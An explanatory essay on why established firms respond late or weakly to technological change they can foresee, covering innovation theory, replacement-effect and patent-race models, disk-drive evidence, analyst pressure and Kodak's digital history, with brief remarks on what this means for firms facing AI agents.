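# Why Firms Underreact to Technological Change They Can Foresee, and What This Implies for AI Agents

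## What a forecastable technological discontinuity is, and what counts as underreacting

A leading firm can lose its market to a new technology that replaces the product it depends on, even when its own staff saw the technology coming. The economist Joseph Schumpeter wrote of "creative destruction" in 1942, and scholars have studied such episodes ever since. An incumbent is a firm that is already in the market when the new technology arrives. The technology is a technological discontinuity if it breaks with the old line of improvement and can make existing skills or products obsolete. Incumbents have often responded late, weakly or without success, and researchers disagree about why. Some point to the profits a firm wants to protect, and others to its routines, its managers' beliefs or their fear. The same question now arises for AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to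 carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction.

The office calculator is a simple case. Early machines were electromechanical and did arithmetic with motors and moving parts. Electronic calculators made the established manufacturers' engineering skills obsolete. Rothaermel and Hill recount in *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets* (2005) that the manufacturers' skills in sales and service also lost their value, because the electronic machines were reliable enough to need no servicing and general office-equipment retailers could sell them. A manufacturer could have predicted that its engineering skills would become obsolete without predicting that its sales and service skills would lose their value too.

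### Four kinds of change

In a 1986 article that much of the later literature builds on, Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson sorted discontinuities by their effect on incumbents' skills. Competence-enhancing discontinuities build on what firms in the industry already know, while competence-destroying ones require new skills and knowledge to develop and make the product. The moves from vacuum tubes to transistors and from transistors to semiconductors were competence-destroying, and Rothaermel and Hill note that each brought a complete turnover in industry leadership. *From Old Competence Destruction to New Competence Access*, a comparison of two discontinuities in anticancer drug research, argues that an incumbent's results also depend on whether it can gain access to the new skills.

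*Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) describes a kind of change that looks minor by this standard but can still ruin a market leader. In its example, a company makes large ceiling fans. A better blade or a stronger motor would be an incremental improvement, while central air conditioning would be a radical change because it brings in compressors and refrigerants. A portable fan would be what the paper calls an architectural innovation. It has much the same blade, motor and controls, but they now sit together in a small housing in the room, and size, weight and airflow affect one another in new ways. The firm's knowledge of the components still applies, but its knowledge of how they fit together becomes useless.

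That second sort of knowledge is hard to inspect because the firm has built it into its organization. The motor group and the blade group meet every week to discuss what mattered in the old design, and each has learned what it can ignore about the other's work. When the portable fan arrives, the groups keep meeting, and nobody notices that they are discussing the wrong things until a design fails. Xerox had a similar problem in the 1970s, when competitors brought out small, reliable copiers. The machines required little new science and Xerox had invented the core technologies, yet it took almost eight years to produce a competitive model and lost half its market share in that time. Similarly, aircraft makers knew they would need expertise in jet engines but did not foresee how differently the engine would interact with the rest of the plane, which Henderson and Clark count among the reasons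 for Boeing's rise.

The fourth kind, disruptive innovation, concerns customers. The term comes from Clayton Christensen's research on computer disk drives, published in a 1997 book. As *Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) recounts, incumbents usually led when a new drive offered more capacity or recording density, which existing customers wanted. When a new drive was worse on those measures but smaller, lighter and more rugged, entrants led and incumbents languished or failed. A disruptive innovation starts out inferior by the accepted standard and appeals to customers at the fringe of the market. Christensen called the ordinary improvements that existing customers ask for "sustaining". Some disruptions begin at the cheap end of an existing market, as small steel mills did. Others, such as the early personal computer, begin with people who previously bought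 nothing, in which case the incumbent may not even detect a competitor.

Writers have since used the word "disruption" for more than the theory covers. Christensen and colleagues found 66,773 general-interest articles from 1993 to 2016 that used the vocabulary of disruption, compared with 133 in management journals. They complain that writers now apply the term to any struggling incumbent.

A technology can fit more than one of these four labels, because they describe effects on different things: a firm's skills, the links between the parts of its product, and its customers. Henderson and Clark classify the pocket transistor radio as architectural, because RCA, the American electronics company, was already accomplished in transistors, circuits and speakers and still could not match Sony's product. Christensen and colleagues list the same radio as a disruption that created a new market. Gans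 (2016), in *The Other Disruption*, uses two broader categories. In demand-side disruption, an innovation changes what customers want and catches the incumbent unawares. In supply-side disruption, the incumbent may understand the innovation well enough but be unable to reorganize itself to produce it. Supply-side disruption matters more for foreseeable change, because a better forecast would not have solved the incumbent's problem.

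### Whether, when, and who profits

Calling a discontinuity forecastable can mean that a firm could have predicted that the new technology would succeed, when it would succeed, or who would make money from it. Firms have correctly predicted that a technology would succeed but been badly wrong about when it would and who would make money from it.

Biotechnology shows why timing is difficult. *How Incumbent Firms Respond to Emerging Technologies* (Birkinshaw, 2023) traces how the large drug companies responded to it. Breakthroughs in gene splicing came in the 1970s, and venture capital reached the first biotechnology firms in the 1980s. By the late 1990s the field still had few profitable drugs, and in 2000 its stock-market bubble burst. A steady stream of approvals began only around 2010, and by 2020 eight of the world's ten best-selling drugs were biological. An executive who said in 1985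 that biotechnology would transform medicine was right, but could have bankrupted a company by investing at full scale then. Eli Lilly bought the biotechnology firm Hybritech for $350 million in 1986 and sold it ten years later for $10 million. Roche paid $2.1 billion in 1990 for control of Genentech, the source of its three best-selling drugs of the 2010s. Both companies had the same broad forecast, and their results differed because of which firm they bought and probably some luck.

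Who profits from a new technology depends largely on complementary assets, which are the other things a firm needs to earn money from it, such as distribution, service or manufacturing. The standard example is the CAT scanner. The British company EMI invented it, but GE Medical Systems profited from it because GE had the hospital relationships and the reputation for service that EMI lacked. David Teece, the economist who developed the idea in 1986, separated generic assets, such as general-purpose factory equipment, which anyone can buy or hire, from specialized assets, which take years to build and are hard to copy. GE's standing with hospitals was a specialized asset.

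Rothaermel and Hill turned this into a prediction. If a competence-destroying technology needs only generic assets, entrants can do without the incumbents, and incumbents as a group should do worse. If it needs specialized assets that incumbents own, entrants must partner with them, and incumbents may even do better than before. They tested this with 26 years of data on four industries that had gone through a discontinuity, and found broad support. Four industries is a small sample, and a group average is weak evidence about any one firm. Still, the result explains how a technology can make incumbents' research expertise obsolete without reducing their profits. An incumbent can also examine in advance whether an entrant would need anything the incumbent owns.

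The internet produced both outcomes within a few years, starting with a shake-out of established booksellers. In banking, Birkinshaw reports, a leading observer predicted in 1996 that the internet would "tear apart banking as we now know it". The observer was right that customers would bank online, but the established banks added the internet to their branches and telephone services and kept their dominant positions in most of the world. A company might likewise be confident that AI agents will take over much of its office work, but have little idea whether this will take two years or ten, or whether the gains will go to the agents' developers, to software firms that already have the customers, or to the customers themselves.

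### How quickly the old technology gives way

Timing has the best-developed theory of the three forecasts. *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* (Adner and Kapoor, 2016) examines why some new technologies take over a market within months while others need decades. Earlier accounts concentrated on the new technology and assumed that it would win once it performed better than the old one. Adner and Kapoor add that customers care about performance in use, which also depends on other products, and that the old technology may keep improving after the new one appears.

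Their running example is the electric car. Its battery and design determine how well the car itself performs, but its usefulness to a driver also depends on charging stations, which are a complement, meaning something the user must combine with the product. If stations are scarce, even an excellent electric car will sell slowly. Meanwhile, the gasoline car can benefit from better engines and cleaner fuel. The pace of substitution therefore depends on how serious the obstacles around the new technology are and how much room remains to improve the old one. Combining these two factors gives four patterns. The Mack Institute, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, uses the names below in *How to Build Resilience in the Face of Disruption*.

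| Obstacles around the new technology | Room to improve the old one | Pattern | Expected pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Little | Creative destruction | Fastest (inkjet printers replacing dot-matrix printers) |
| Few | Much | Robust coexistence | Gradual, with both technologies competing for a long time |
| Many | Little | Illusion of resilience | Very slow at first, then very fast |
| Many | Much | Robust resilience | Slowest (radio-frequency identification chips against bar codes) |

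The illusion of resilience is the dangerous pattern for an incumbent. The old technology keeps its high market share for years only because something is holding up its rival, such as a missing standard or a complement that nobody can yet make well enough. A manager who looks at the share will conclude that customers prefer the old technology. Once another firm removes the obstacle, customers switch quickly and the incumbent has little time to respond. Adner and Kapoor suggest that market growth is one visible difference between this pattern and true resilience. A truly resilient technology holds a high share of a growing market, but under the illusion of resilience the market has probably stopped growing.

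To test the theory, they examined lithography tools, the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Between 1972 and 2009, a new generation of these tools challenged the dominant one ten times. Each new generation could print finer detail than the old one when it first went on sale, and the chip manufacturers who bought the tools knew this and badly wanted finer detail. Differences in how quickly new generations replaced old ones are therefore unlikely to come from buyers' ignorance or indifference.

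A formula from optics shows how the surrounding products come in. The smallest feature that a tool can print is

resolution = k₁ × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA describes the lens and the design of the tool, and k₁ depends on two complements that the chip manufacturer has to add: the mask that carries the pattern and the light-sensitive coating on the wafer. A smaller result is better. A 20 percent reduction in k₁ helps exactly as much as a 20 percent cut in wavelength, so better masks and coatings can keep an old tool competitive while its manufacturer changes nothing. The same dependence can hold back a new tool, if its shorter wavelength needs a mask or a coating that does not exist yet.

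Adner and Kapoor used technical journals and interviews with industry experts to rate the obstacles and the room for improvement in each contest as high or low. They then counted the years from the new generation's first sale until it outsold the old one. Some generations took over almost at once, others took much longer, and at least three (electron-beam, X-ray and 157-nanometer tools) never took off despite years of work. The ratings matched these differences in pace well. This is strong support for a study of its size, but it comes from ten cases in one industry, and many of the experts would already have known how a contest ended when they described its obstacles. The theory is a good guide to what an incumbent should watch, but it does not predict when a new generation will take over.

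The industry's history also shows the risk of relying on any single classification. Adner and Kapoor classify all ten generations as sustaining innovations, which incumbents in the disk-drive industry tended to handle well. But Henderson and Clark, who studied the same industry as Adner and Kapoor up to 1986, found four waves of architectural change, and a new entrant took the lead each time. Incumbents who asked only whether their customers wanted the new product would have missed the danger.

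### The benchmark for underreaction

An incumbent underreacts when it responds less, or later, than its own interest required, given what it could have known at the time. That interest includes the profit on its old product. The new product may replace part of that profit, which weakens the firm's incentive to introduce it (economists call this the replacement effect). A response can therefore be slower than customers or society have good reason to want without being an underreaction. The response also has to be compared with the firm's alternatives, which usually include waiting.

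Take a firm that can invest 50 today in a technology that may or may not arrive. If it arrives, the investment earns 120. If it does not, the 50 is gone. The firm can also wait a year, by which time it will know. It then spends the 50 only if the technology has arrived, but as a latecomer it earns 90. With p as the probability of arrival, the expected profits are

acting now: 120p − 50

waiting: p × (90 − 50) = 40p

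Acting now is better than waiting when 120p − 50 exceeds 40p, which is when p is above 50/80, or 62.5 percent. If the firm puts the chance at one half, acting now is worth 10 on average and waiting is worth 20. The additional 10 is the option value of waiting, which is what a firm gains by delaying an investment until uncertainty falls. Acting now would make money on average at any probability above about 42 percent, so between 42 and 62.5 percent a manager can present a sound business case for investing now even though the firm should wait. Delay is therefore not an error at any probability below 62.5 percent.

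The threshold equals the money at risk if the technology fails, divided by the sum of that money and what the delay costs if the technology succeeds: 50 / (50 + 30), or 62.5 percent. If customers switch slowly, a latecomer might still earn 110, which raises the threshold to 83 percent. If they switch all at once, as in the illusion of resilience, a latecomer might earn only 60, which lowers it to 45 percent. Two firms that think a technology is equally likely to succeed can therefore have good reason to act differently if they expect customers to switch at different speeds.

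Small early spending does not by itself prove underreaction, because a partial measure can be the best response. Suppose the firm spends 5 now on a pilot project or an alliance, and what it learns lets it earn 110 instead of 90 if it follows a year later. This is better than simply waiting if the probability is above 25 percent, and full commitment is better still only above 75 percent. The large drug companies did something like this in the 1980s and 1990s, when all of them formed research alliances with biotechnology firms. Birkinshaw describes the sums as small compared with their research budgets. Some of the laggards paid heavily later, including AstraZeneca, which spent $15.6 billion on MedImmune alone, but by 2020 every company he followed drew at least a tenth of its drug sales from biological products.

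Two assumptions in the example are worth questioning whenever a firm relies on them. The first is that the firm will learn something by waiting; if it doesn't, it has only lost time. The second is that the firm will still be able to respond after waiting a year. Xerox needed almost eight years to respond to a product whose components it understood perfectly well, and an incumbent that needs so long to respond has much less time to wait than it would calculate from its financial model.

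### Four failures, and how hindsight blurs them

"The company missed it" can describe four different failures, which call for different remedies. In *Putting choice in the spotlight to advance theory on organizational adaptation*, Carter (2020) criticizes research on incumbents for mostly correlating a firm's characteristics with its eventual results and skipping the choices of whether, when and how to respond. Managers have to interpret a development before they can make those choices, and a response can fail at the interpretation or at any of the three choices.

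The firm may have made no forecast. This is most likely when the new product sells to people who were never the firm's customers, or when the change is in the product's architecture and the firm's usual reports leave it out. Failing to forecast the change counts as underreaction only if the firm could have known it was coming.

In other firms, someone made the forecast but the people in charge did not believe it. Engineers at RCA's research center built a prototype of the portable transistor radio in the mid-1950s, but the company saw little reason to pursue what looked like an inferior product. For years afterward, Sony made its radios with technology licensed from RCA.

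A firm's failure to act on a forecast it believes is harder to explain, and it is what most people mean by a foreseeable failure. According to the Mack Institute's summary of research by Rahul Kapoor and Thomas Klueter, even pharmaceutical companies that foresaw the threat from a new technology often failed to work out a new way to bring it to market. They struggled more when the technology posed a greater threat to their existing business model.

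Finally, a firm may act and fail. AcaWiki's *Underinvestment and incompetence as responses to radical innovation*, a summary of a 1993 article by Rebecca Henderson on the lithography industry, reports that established firms invested heavily in new technologies but got less out of them than entrants did. Kodak, which forecast digital photography early and spent heavily on it, is at least partly such a case. Such a firm may not have underreacted at all. It may have responded on the right scale but lacked the ability to carry the response out, or no profitable response may have existed.

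These distinctions are difficult to apply to a real company because everyone who tells its story knows how it ended. On the podcast Beauty At Work, the host credited Scott Anthony, who writes on disruption, with the remark that he has never met a market leader who did not see the disruption coming. That may well be true, but a large company employs many people who think about the future, so a historian who starts from the winning technology and searches the archive will usually find that one of them predicted it. Whether the company should have acted on that prediction depends on how many similar memos praised technologies that failed. The makers of lithography tools, for example, had X-ray machines that printed finer detail than anything on sale, and a firm that stayed out of X-ray lithography looks sensible today only because the technology never took off.

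Hindsight distorts how people judge each of the four failures. One warning among dozens becomes "the forecast", so a firm that had no real forecast appears to have ignored one. Managers who reasonably put the odds at 40 percent appear to have been in denial. A deliberate wait looks like paralysis. In the example above, a firm is right to wait at even odds, but half the time the technology will arrive and the firm will earn 40 instead of the 70 it would have earned by acting immediately. When a serious attempt fails, people tend to remember it as halfhearted.

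The same distortion can make a reasonable investment look like a mistake. Commentators treat General Motors' heavy losses on the EV1, an early electric car, and Time Warner's on its merger with AOL as blunders, but a firm that acts at the right moment on a 70 percent chance will still lose its money three times in ten. Birkinshaw's method partly guards against this distortion because he chose his 58 companies for leading their industries in 1990, before the technologies in question had transformed anything, and followed them for thirty years regardless of how they fared. For a single company, the best protection is evidence from before the outcome: what managers wrote about the odds, what they spent, and what they said would change their minds.

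## Why protecting existing profits can delay a response

When an incumbent introduces a new product, it often loses sales of its old one, which economists call cannibalization. Economists have argued since the 1960s about whether this is a good reason to hold the new product back. The answer depends mostly on what would happen to profits from the old product if the incumbent did nothing.

### Arrow's replacement effect

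The economist Kenneth Arrow made the basic argument in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). He compared how much an invention that lowers production costs is worth to a monopolist and to an outside inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry. If yearly profit is P before the invention and P′ afterward, the monopolist gains only P′ − P. The outside inventor has no old profit to lose, and gains all of P′ if the invention is good enough to make the old method useless.

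Suppose that customers buy 100 − p units a year at a price of p, and that each unit costs 60 to make. A monopolist maximizes its profit by charging 80, which sells 20 units and earns 400 a year. An invention then cuts the unit cost to 10. The monopolist's best price is now 55, at which it sells 45 units and earns 2,025, or 1,625 more than before. An outsider with a patent on the same invention can collect the full 2,025 in royalties, because anyone still using the old method would lose money at a price of 55. Economists call an invention drastic when it lowers the monopoly price below the old unit cost, as this one does.

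A smaller invention might cut the unit cost to 40. The monopolist's profit would then rise from 400 to 900, a gain of 500. An outsider cannot push the price above 60, because producers would return to the old method. But it can collect a royalty of 20 on each of the 40 units that customers buy at that price, for a total of 800. If developing the invention costs the equivalent of 600 a year, an outsider should develop it but the monopolist should not. The monopolist is acting in its own interest when it refuses, so its refusal is not an underreaction.

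Arrow proved that, under his assumptions, the outsider's incentive is always larger than the monopolist's. He also showed that the difference grows with the size of the invention until it equals the old profit, which is 400 here, while the ratio shrinks. The outsider's incentive is almost twice the monopolist's for a trivial improvement, 1.6 times for the cut to 40, and 1.25 times for the cut to 10. An existing profit is therefore a weak reason to turn down a technology that would multiply it. It is a much stronger reason when the new product would earn less than the old one. That case cannot arise in Arrow's model, where inventions only lower costs, but incumbents often face it, as Kodak did with its high margins on film.

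In *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of research on competition and innovation, Gilbert (2006) credits the economist Jean Tirole with the name "replacement effect" and warns that Arrow's result does not carry over directly to new products. A firm has no reason to keep using an old production method once it has a cheaper one, but it can sell a new product alongside an old one. A monopolist can offer the two products to different customers, and may earn more from the new one than an entrant competing against the old one could. In one such model, from *Product Innovation Incentives*, the monopolist has a stronger incentive to innovate than an entrant whenever the new product is the better of the two.

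### When a rival can innovate too

Arrow assumed that nobody else could invent in the monopolist's market, so the monopolist faced no threat from challengers. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped this assumption in a 1982 article on preemptive patenting and found, contrary to Arrow, that the monopolist had a stronger incentive to invent than a challenger did.

Suppose that an entrant will patent the invention that cuts the unit cost to 40 unless the incumbent patents it first. With the patent, the entrant would charge just under 60 and earn about 800 a year, leaving the incumbent with nothing. The incumbent would earn 900 a year with the patent and zero without it, whereas Arrow's monopolist would still earn 400 without the invention. The incumbent will therefore pay up to 900 a year for the patent, while the entrant will pay only about 800, so the incumbent innovates first. A monopolist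 usually earns more than two competitors combined, so the incumbent loses more from competition than the entrant gains. For the same reason, an incumbent may patent a technology it never intends to use.

In *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, Salant (1982) objected that the result depends on an unstated assumption that nobody can sell a patent. If firms can trade patents, the entrant wins the race whenever it is better at research, and the incumbent can buy the technology afterward. So an incumbent that spends little on its own research may be planning to buy the technology later.

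Reinganum (1982), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, found that the incumbent is again reluctant to invest when research is uncertain. In Gilbert and Newbery's race, the firm willing to spend more always wins. The entrant's plans determine when the old profit will end, and the incumbent only has to finish slightly earlier. In Reinganum's race, spending more only raises a firm's chance of succeeding early. Nobody knows when a firm will succeed, and the incumbent keeps earning its old profit until one does.

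With the drastic invention, either firm would earn 2,025 a year by winning and nothing by losing. The entrant earns nothing today, while the incumbent already earns 400 a year. Successful research by the incumbent would end that existing profit sooner, so it spends less than the entrant and is more likely to lose its market. When the invention is smaller, the incumbent stands to win more than the entrant (900 against 800). This gives it a reason to spend more, so either firm may spend more than the other, depending on the numbers.

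| Model | Who can innovate | What ends the old profit | Who has the stronger incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow | In a monopoly, only the incumbent | Only the incumbent's own innovation | The outsider |
| Gilbert and Newbery | Both, and the higher spender wins for certain | The entrant's patent, unless the incumbent gets there first | The incumbent |
| Reinganum | Both, with uncertain results | Whichever firm succeeds first, on an unknown date | The entrant, if the invention is drastic |

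Actual research is rarely as predictable as in Gilbert and Newbery's model. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out that when research is fully predictable, even a tiny lead lets a firm shut out its rival. In Reinganum's models of 1981 and 1982, a firm's past research doesn't affect its current chance of success, so no firm can pull ahead. Most industries are probably somewhere in between, because experience helps but doesn't guarantee success.

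The effect of existing profits also depends on how many rivals could enter. Etro's *Innovation by Leaders* studies a patent race that anyone may enter and in which the incumbent can commit to a level of research in advance. The replacement effect disappears in this model because, if the incumbent does less research, outsiders do more, and the old profit ends at about the same time anyway. The incumbent also has more reason to invest than any outsider.

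### When the old profit should count

The dates matter more than the patents, as an example without patents shows. An incumbent's old product earns 100 a year. A new product will eventually replace it, earning 30 a year for a firm that enters early and 10 a year for one that enters late. The incumbent can launch the new product now or wait until customers switch.

Suppose first that customers would switch in two years if the incumbent stayed out, but will switch at once if it enters, perhaps because they trust its brand. If the incumbent enters, it earns 30 instead of 100 in each of those two years, so it loses 140. After that, it earns 30 a year instead of 10. At 20 a year, it needs seven years to regain the 140, so it breaks even nine years after the launch. Because later profits are worth less than earlier ones, the seven years become about fourteen at an interest rate of 10 percent, and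 above roughly 13 percent the firm never recovers the loss. Waiting could easily be the right decision. The firm faces no uncertainty in this example, so the option value of waiting is not the reason it waits.

Now suppose that customers will switch in two years whatever the incumbent does, because other firms are about to sell the new product. The incumbent earns 100 a year until then whether or not it prepares. After that, it earns 30 a year if it has prepared and 10 if it has not. The extra 20 a year from preparing only has to cover the cost of developing the product. The old profit doesn't affect the decision, even if it is 1,000 a year, because the incumbent earns it for the same two years either way.

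The replacement effect therefore justifies delay only while the firm can influence the timing of the switch. Between the two extremes, the loss is proportional to the firm's influence. If the firm's entry brings the switch forward by six months, the firm loses 35 and needs less than two years to regain it.

A manager should compare the new product's 30 with what the old product will earn if the firm stays out, but can easily compare it with the 100 that the old product earns today. The fall from 100 to 30 then seems to result from entering, although in the second case most of it will happen anyway. The right decision can also change quickly. A firm that is the only owner of a complement the new technology needs can hold that technology back, but it should stop waiting once a competitor finds a substitute, even if its old sales have not yet fallen. A software company that charges for each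 human user has a similar problem if AI agents would let its customers manage with fewer users, because refusing to sell agents protects its revenue only if nobody else sells them.

### How much cannibalization mattered in disk drives

Theory cannot determine which of these forces was stronger in a given industry. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2017) measures them in hard disk drives, the industry from which Christensen drew his theory of disruption. It finds that cannibalization can explain at least 57 percent of the gap between incumbents and entrants in adopting the new technology. Igami's 2013 draft, which describes the method at length, gave 51 percent.

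The data come from DISK/TREND Reports, an annual trade publication that covered nearly every drive manufacturer in the world. Over several generations of smaller drives, only about half of the incumbents ever adopted the next size, and those that did were about two years behind the entrants. Igami focused on the switch from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998. Both sizes went into desktop computers, so a firm that sold the new drive was likely to lose sales of the old one.

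Igami first used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers substituted one size for the other. From this he inferred production costs, and then what a firm would earn in each year with any given number of competitors. He then modeled the industry as a game in which each incumbent decides every year whether to leave the market, continue with the old drive, or pay a one-time cost to add the new one, while anticipating its rivals' choices. He estimated the one-time costs that best fit what the firms had done. Economists call such a study structural because it models the decisions that produced the data, which lets the researcher simulate what firms would have done without a particular motive.

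To remove cannibalization, Igami split each incumbent into two independent firms, one that made only old drives and one that was free to launch new ones. He measured the gap as the difference between the shares of entrants and incumbents that had adopted the new drive, averaged over the first half of the period. In the draft, the split reduced the gap from 10.3 percentage points to 5.3. When he restored cannibalization and instead removed the incentive to get in ahead of rivals, the gap grew to 16.5 points. Preemption, the motive Gilbert and Newbery described, therefore made incumbents adopt sooner than they otherwise would have, even though no patent could keep everyone else out. Igami and Nathan Yang found that a trade-off between cannibalization and preemption also shaped the growth of hamburger chains in Canada, whose new restaurants can take customers from their existing ones.

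In the simulated history, an incumbent that delays can also reach a point where it is sensible never to adopt. An incumbent's chance of adopting the new drive in a given year rose to 37 percent by 1988, just before demand took off, and then dropped to 1 percent. By that time about a dozen firms were making the new drives, and another one could not expect to recover its costs. An incumbent that did nothing in 1990 may therefore have been right, whether or not it should have acted in 1986.

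Igami also estimated that adopting the new drive cost incumbents less than half of what it cost entrants, and argued that much of what looks like organizational inertia may be cannibalization. This evidence is weaker because the entrants' cost includes the cost of entering the business, most of which a firm could recover by selling the business. Igami acknowledges that after subtracting this, entrants may have been the better innovators, so his estimates don't rule out the slow routines that other researchers blame.

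A more basic limitation is that the model assumes every firm correctly foresees demand and costs and chooses its best response, so it cannot show how many managers misjudged the new drive. The 57 percent is the share of the lag that cannibalization can explain if the firms were rational. If the estimate is right, more than half of the lag in the best-known example of incumbents falling behind may have been in the incumbents' own interest.

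### Pressure from investors

Managers may also protect the old product because the stock market rewards them for it. Benner (2007), in *The incumbent discount*, proposed that investors have a fixed idea of what kind of company an incumbent is, and that its share price falls to the extent that a new technology forces it to become something else. She then studied securities analysts, who write reports advising investors on which shares to buy. *Financial market reactions following technological discontinuities* found that analysts' reports barely mentioned digital photography or internet telephony. Benner (2010), in *Securities Analysts and Incumbent Response to Radical Technological Change*, later used the same two industries to examine how analysts treated the incumbents' different strategies.

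Benner coded 814 reports on Kodak and Polaroid that analysts at five investment firms wrote between 1990 and 2001. Both companies sold digital cameras as well as hybrid products, which combined film with digital technology. *Securities Analysts' Reports Slow Adoption of New Technology* (2010), a summary from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, reports that from 1990 to 1996 the analysts mentioned Kodak's hybrid Photo CD 38 times and its hybrid APS camera system 144 times, but never mentioned its new digital camera, the DCS 100. A search of the press for the same years found 493 articles about Kodak's digital products, so the analysts almost certainly knew about them. When analysts upgraded Kodak's shares to "buy", they consistently cited the performance of film.

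For telephony, Benner studied 420 reports that analysts at two banks wrote between 2002 and 2005 about four regional American telephone companies (Verizon, Qwest, SBC and BellSouth). All four companies faced competition from internet calling, and Verizon, Qwest and SBC launched internet calling products. The analysts ignored these products but mentioned the companies' applications to offer ordinary long-distance service nearly 800 times.

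Benner suggests two explanations for the analysts' indifference. Analysts may hold on to familiar methods until a new technology visibly affects profits, or their models may be unable to value a strategy without a track record. Either could discourage a manager who cares about the share price from pursuing such a strategy. However, Benner studied what analysts wrote and did not measure its effect on managers, so her evidence does not fully support the headline of the INFORMS summary. Kodak and Polaroid both launched digital cameras despite the analysts' indifference.

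The analysts may also have been right. Their job was to judge what Kodak's shares were worth, and a digital camera that earned little would add little to that value, however much press coverage it received. Kodak's shareholders could buy shares in other companies if they wanted to profit from digital photography. They might even have done best if Kodak had invested less in digital products and paid out more of its film profits.

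This defense justifies the analysts' lack of interest in digital cameras but not their enthusiasm for film. An analyst who expected digital photography to earn little and to destroy the film business should have lowered the value of Kodak's shares. An analyst who recommended the shares because of film had to believe that film profits would last. Benner reports that success generally did not follow the optimism about film-based products, and Polaroid declared bankruptcy in 2001. The analysts have a better case in telephony. The study covers only three years, and SBC was strong enough to merge with AT&T in 2005, so the attention to long-distance service may have been justified.

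### Managers' horizons and pay

A manager's own interest can differ from the firm's even if investors are patient. In the earlier example, early entry costs the firm 140 in the first two years and takes seven more years to pay off. A manager who plans to leave after five years will see 140 lost and only 60 regained. The same can happen when the firm cannot influence when customers will switch and ought to prepare. If they will switch in four years and the manager retires in three, the manager bears the whole cost of preparing and sees none of the benefit. If the manager delays for this reason, the firm is underreacting, because its owners lose by the delay.

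Paying managers in shares should help, because the share price can rise as soon as investors recognize the new product's value. Benner's findings give some reason to doubt that investors will do so in time. Neither the example nor her study shows how often short horizons have delayed a response. A manager with a long career ahead can also make the same choice for other reasons.

Pay also matters further down the organization. The standard advice to an incumbent is to put the new technology into a separate unit and reward its employees differently. *Organizational Rigidity, Incentives and Technological Change* (Kaplan and Henderson, 2005) examines why so many firms keep the old pay system anyway. Its explanation starts from the fact that a firm can seldom measure how much an employee's work contributes to profit, so it has to rely on its managers' judgment, which no contract can spell out.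 For example, an engineer works weekends on a project because managers have long noticed and rewarded such effort.

A radically new technology undermines this arrangement. Managers can recognize good work in the old business but not in the new one, where they also have no record of rewarding it. An engineer who joins the new unit cannot tell whether managers will count a project that fails for good reasons as useful work. Employees in the old business may see a new pay scheme as a broken promise, especially if the new unit gets the larger rewards. Some firms try to avoid this resentment by moving the new unit far from headquarters, but the unit may then lose access to the knowledge and complementary assets that were the incumbent's main advantage over an entrant.

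Kaplan and Henderson's theory gives a reason why a firm can fail even after its leaders have decided to invest, but they did not compare pay at firms that responded well and firms that responded badly. They also doubt that anyone can cleanly separate incentives from beliefs, because employees rewarded for years for improving the old product learn what the firm values and can come to believe sincerely that what is good for them is good for the company.

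## Kodak: an early forecast, heavy investment and failure

Eastman Kodak built a portable digital camera in 1975, and by 1978 its forecasters expected digital photography to replace film in the 2000s. The company spent heavily on digital photography for decades and led the American market for digital cameras in 2004 and 2005, but it filed for bankruptcy in January 2012. Business writers often use Kodak as an example of an incumbent that foresaw a new technology and did too little about it, but its heavy spending and market lead make it far from obvious that it underreacted.

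*The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (2025), by management scholars Natalya Vinokurova and Rahul Kapoor, is the most thorough history. It draws on company archives, annual reports, analysts' reports and the press. The pair earlier wrote two drafts of a more combative paper, *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal* (2022). The fuller draft also uses interviews with 27 people who took part in Kodak's digital efforts and had averaged 24 years at the company. To guard against faulty memories, the researchers compared the interviews with executives' speeches, organization charts, the employee newspaper and annual reports from 1958 to 2006.

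### The prototype and the forecasts

Kodak earned its profits from film and sold cameras cheaply to create demand for it. Color film was hard to make. In *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2016), Willy Shih, who ran Kodak's digital camera division from 1997 to 2003, describes machines that laid up to 24 layers of chemicals on a plastic sheet in the dark as it moved at 300 feet a minute. Only Fujifilm and the European company Agfa-Gevaert had the skill and scale to compete seriously with Kodak.

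The engineer Steve Sasson completed the digital prototype in Kodak's equipment division laboratory. It recorded 10,000 pixels, while a frame of 35-millimeter film held the equivalent of about 10 million. In a technical report, Sasson predicted a small consumer camera with removable memory, whose pictures people could send over ordinary communication lines. Senior managers objected that customers would not want to look at photographs on a television, that the images were poor and that the camera would be expensive. Vinokurova and Kapoor's draft of June 2022 adds that Douglass Harvey, the division's head, let the work continue, saying, "Yes, and I hope you will fail."

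Harvey's remark is good evidence that Kodak's managers feared for the film business, but it does not show that they made the wrong decision. Their practical objections remained valid for about twenty years.

Both drafts mention the 1978 forecasts, but the published article does not. A January 2012 Economist article, quoted in *Dead Media Beat* (2012), describes a similar document. Larry Matteson, a former Kodak executive, recalled writing a report in 1979 that predicted digital photography would take over government reconnaissance first, then professional photography and finally the mass market, all by 2010. Matteson is one of the 27 interviewees, so the two accounts are not independent. If he remembered the report correctly, it was a very good forecast, since digital cameras began to outsell film cameras in 2002. But a manager in 1985 could not have worked out how much to spend on digital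 cameras from a prediction that film would lose its market by 2010.

Sony's experience soon showed the risk of acting too early. In August 1981 it demonstrated the Mavica, an electronic still camera that recorded 279,300 pixels and that Sony expected to sell for about $660. At the time, four-fifths of the film cameras in use had cost less than $50, and they took much sharper pictures. The Mavica did not go on sale in the United States until 1987, when it cost $4,000 and its makers were aiming it at newspapers instead of consumers.

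### Digital cameras and hybrid products

Sony's demonstration nevertheless persuaded Kodak's leaders to take digital photography seriously. According to Vinokurova and Kapoor's fuller draft, Kodak devoted a third of its research budget to digital technology from the early 1980s. In 1986 it built the first image sensor with more than a million pixels. In 1991 it introduced a professional digital camera, the DCS, at $20,000 to $25,000, and had sold 974 by 1994.

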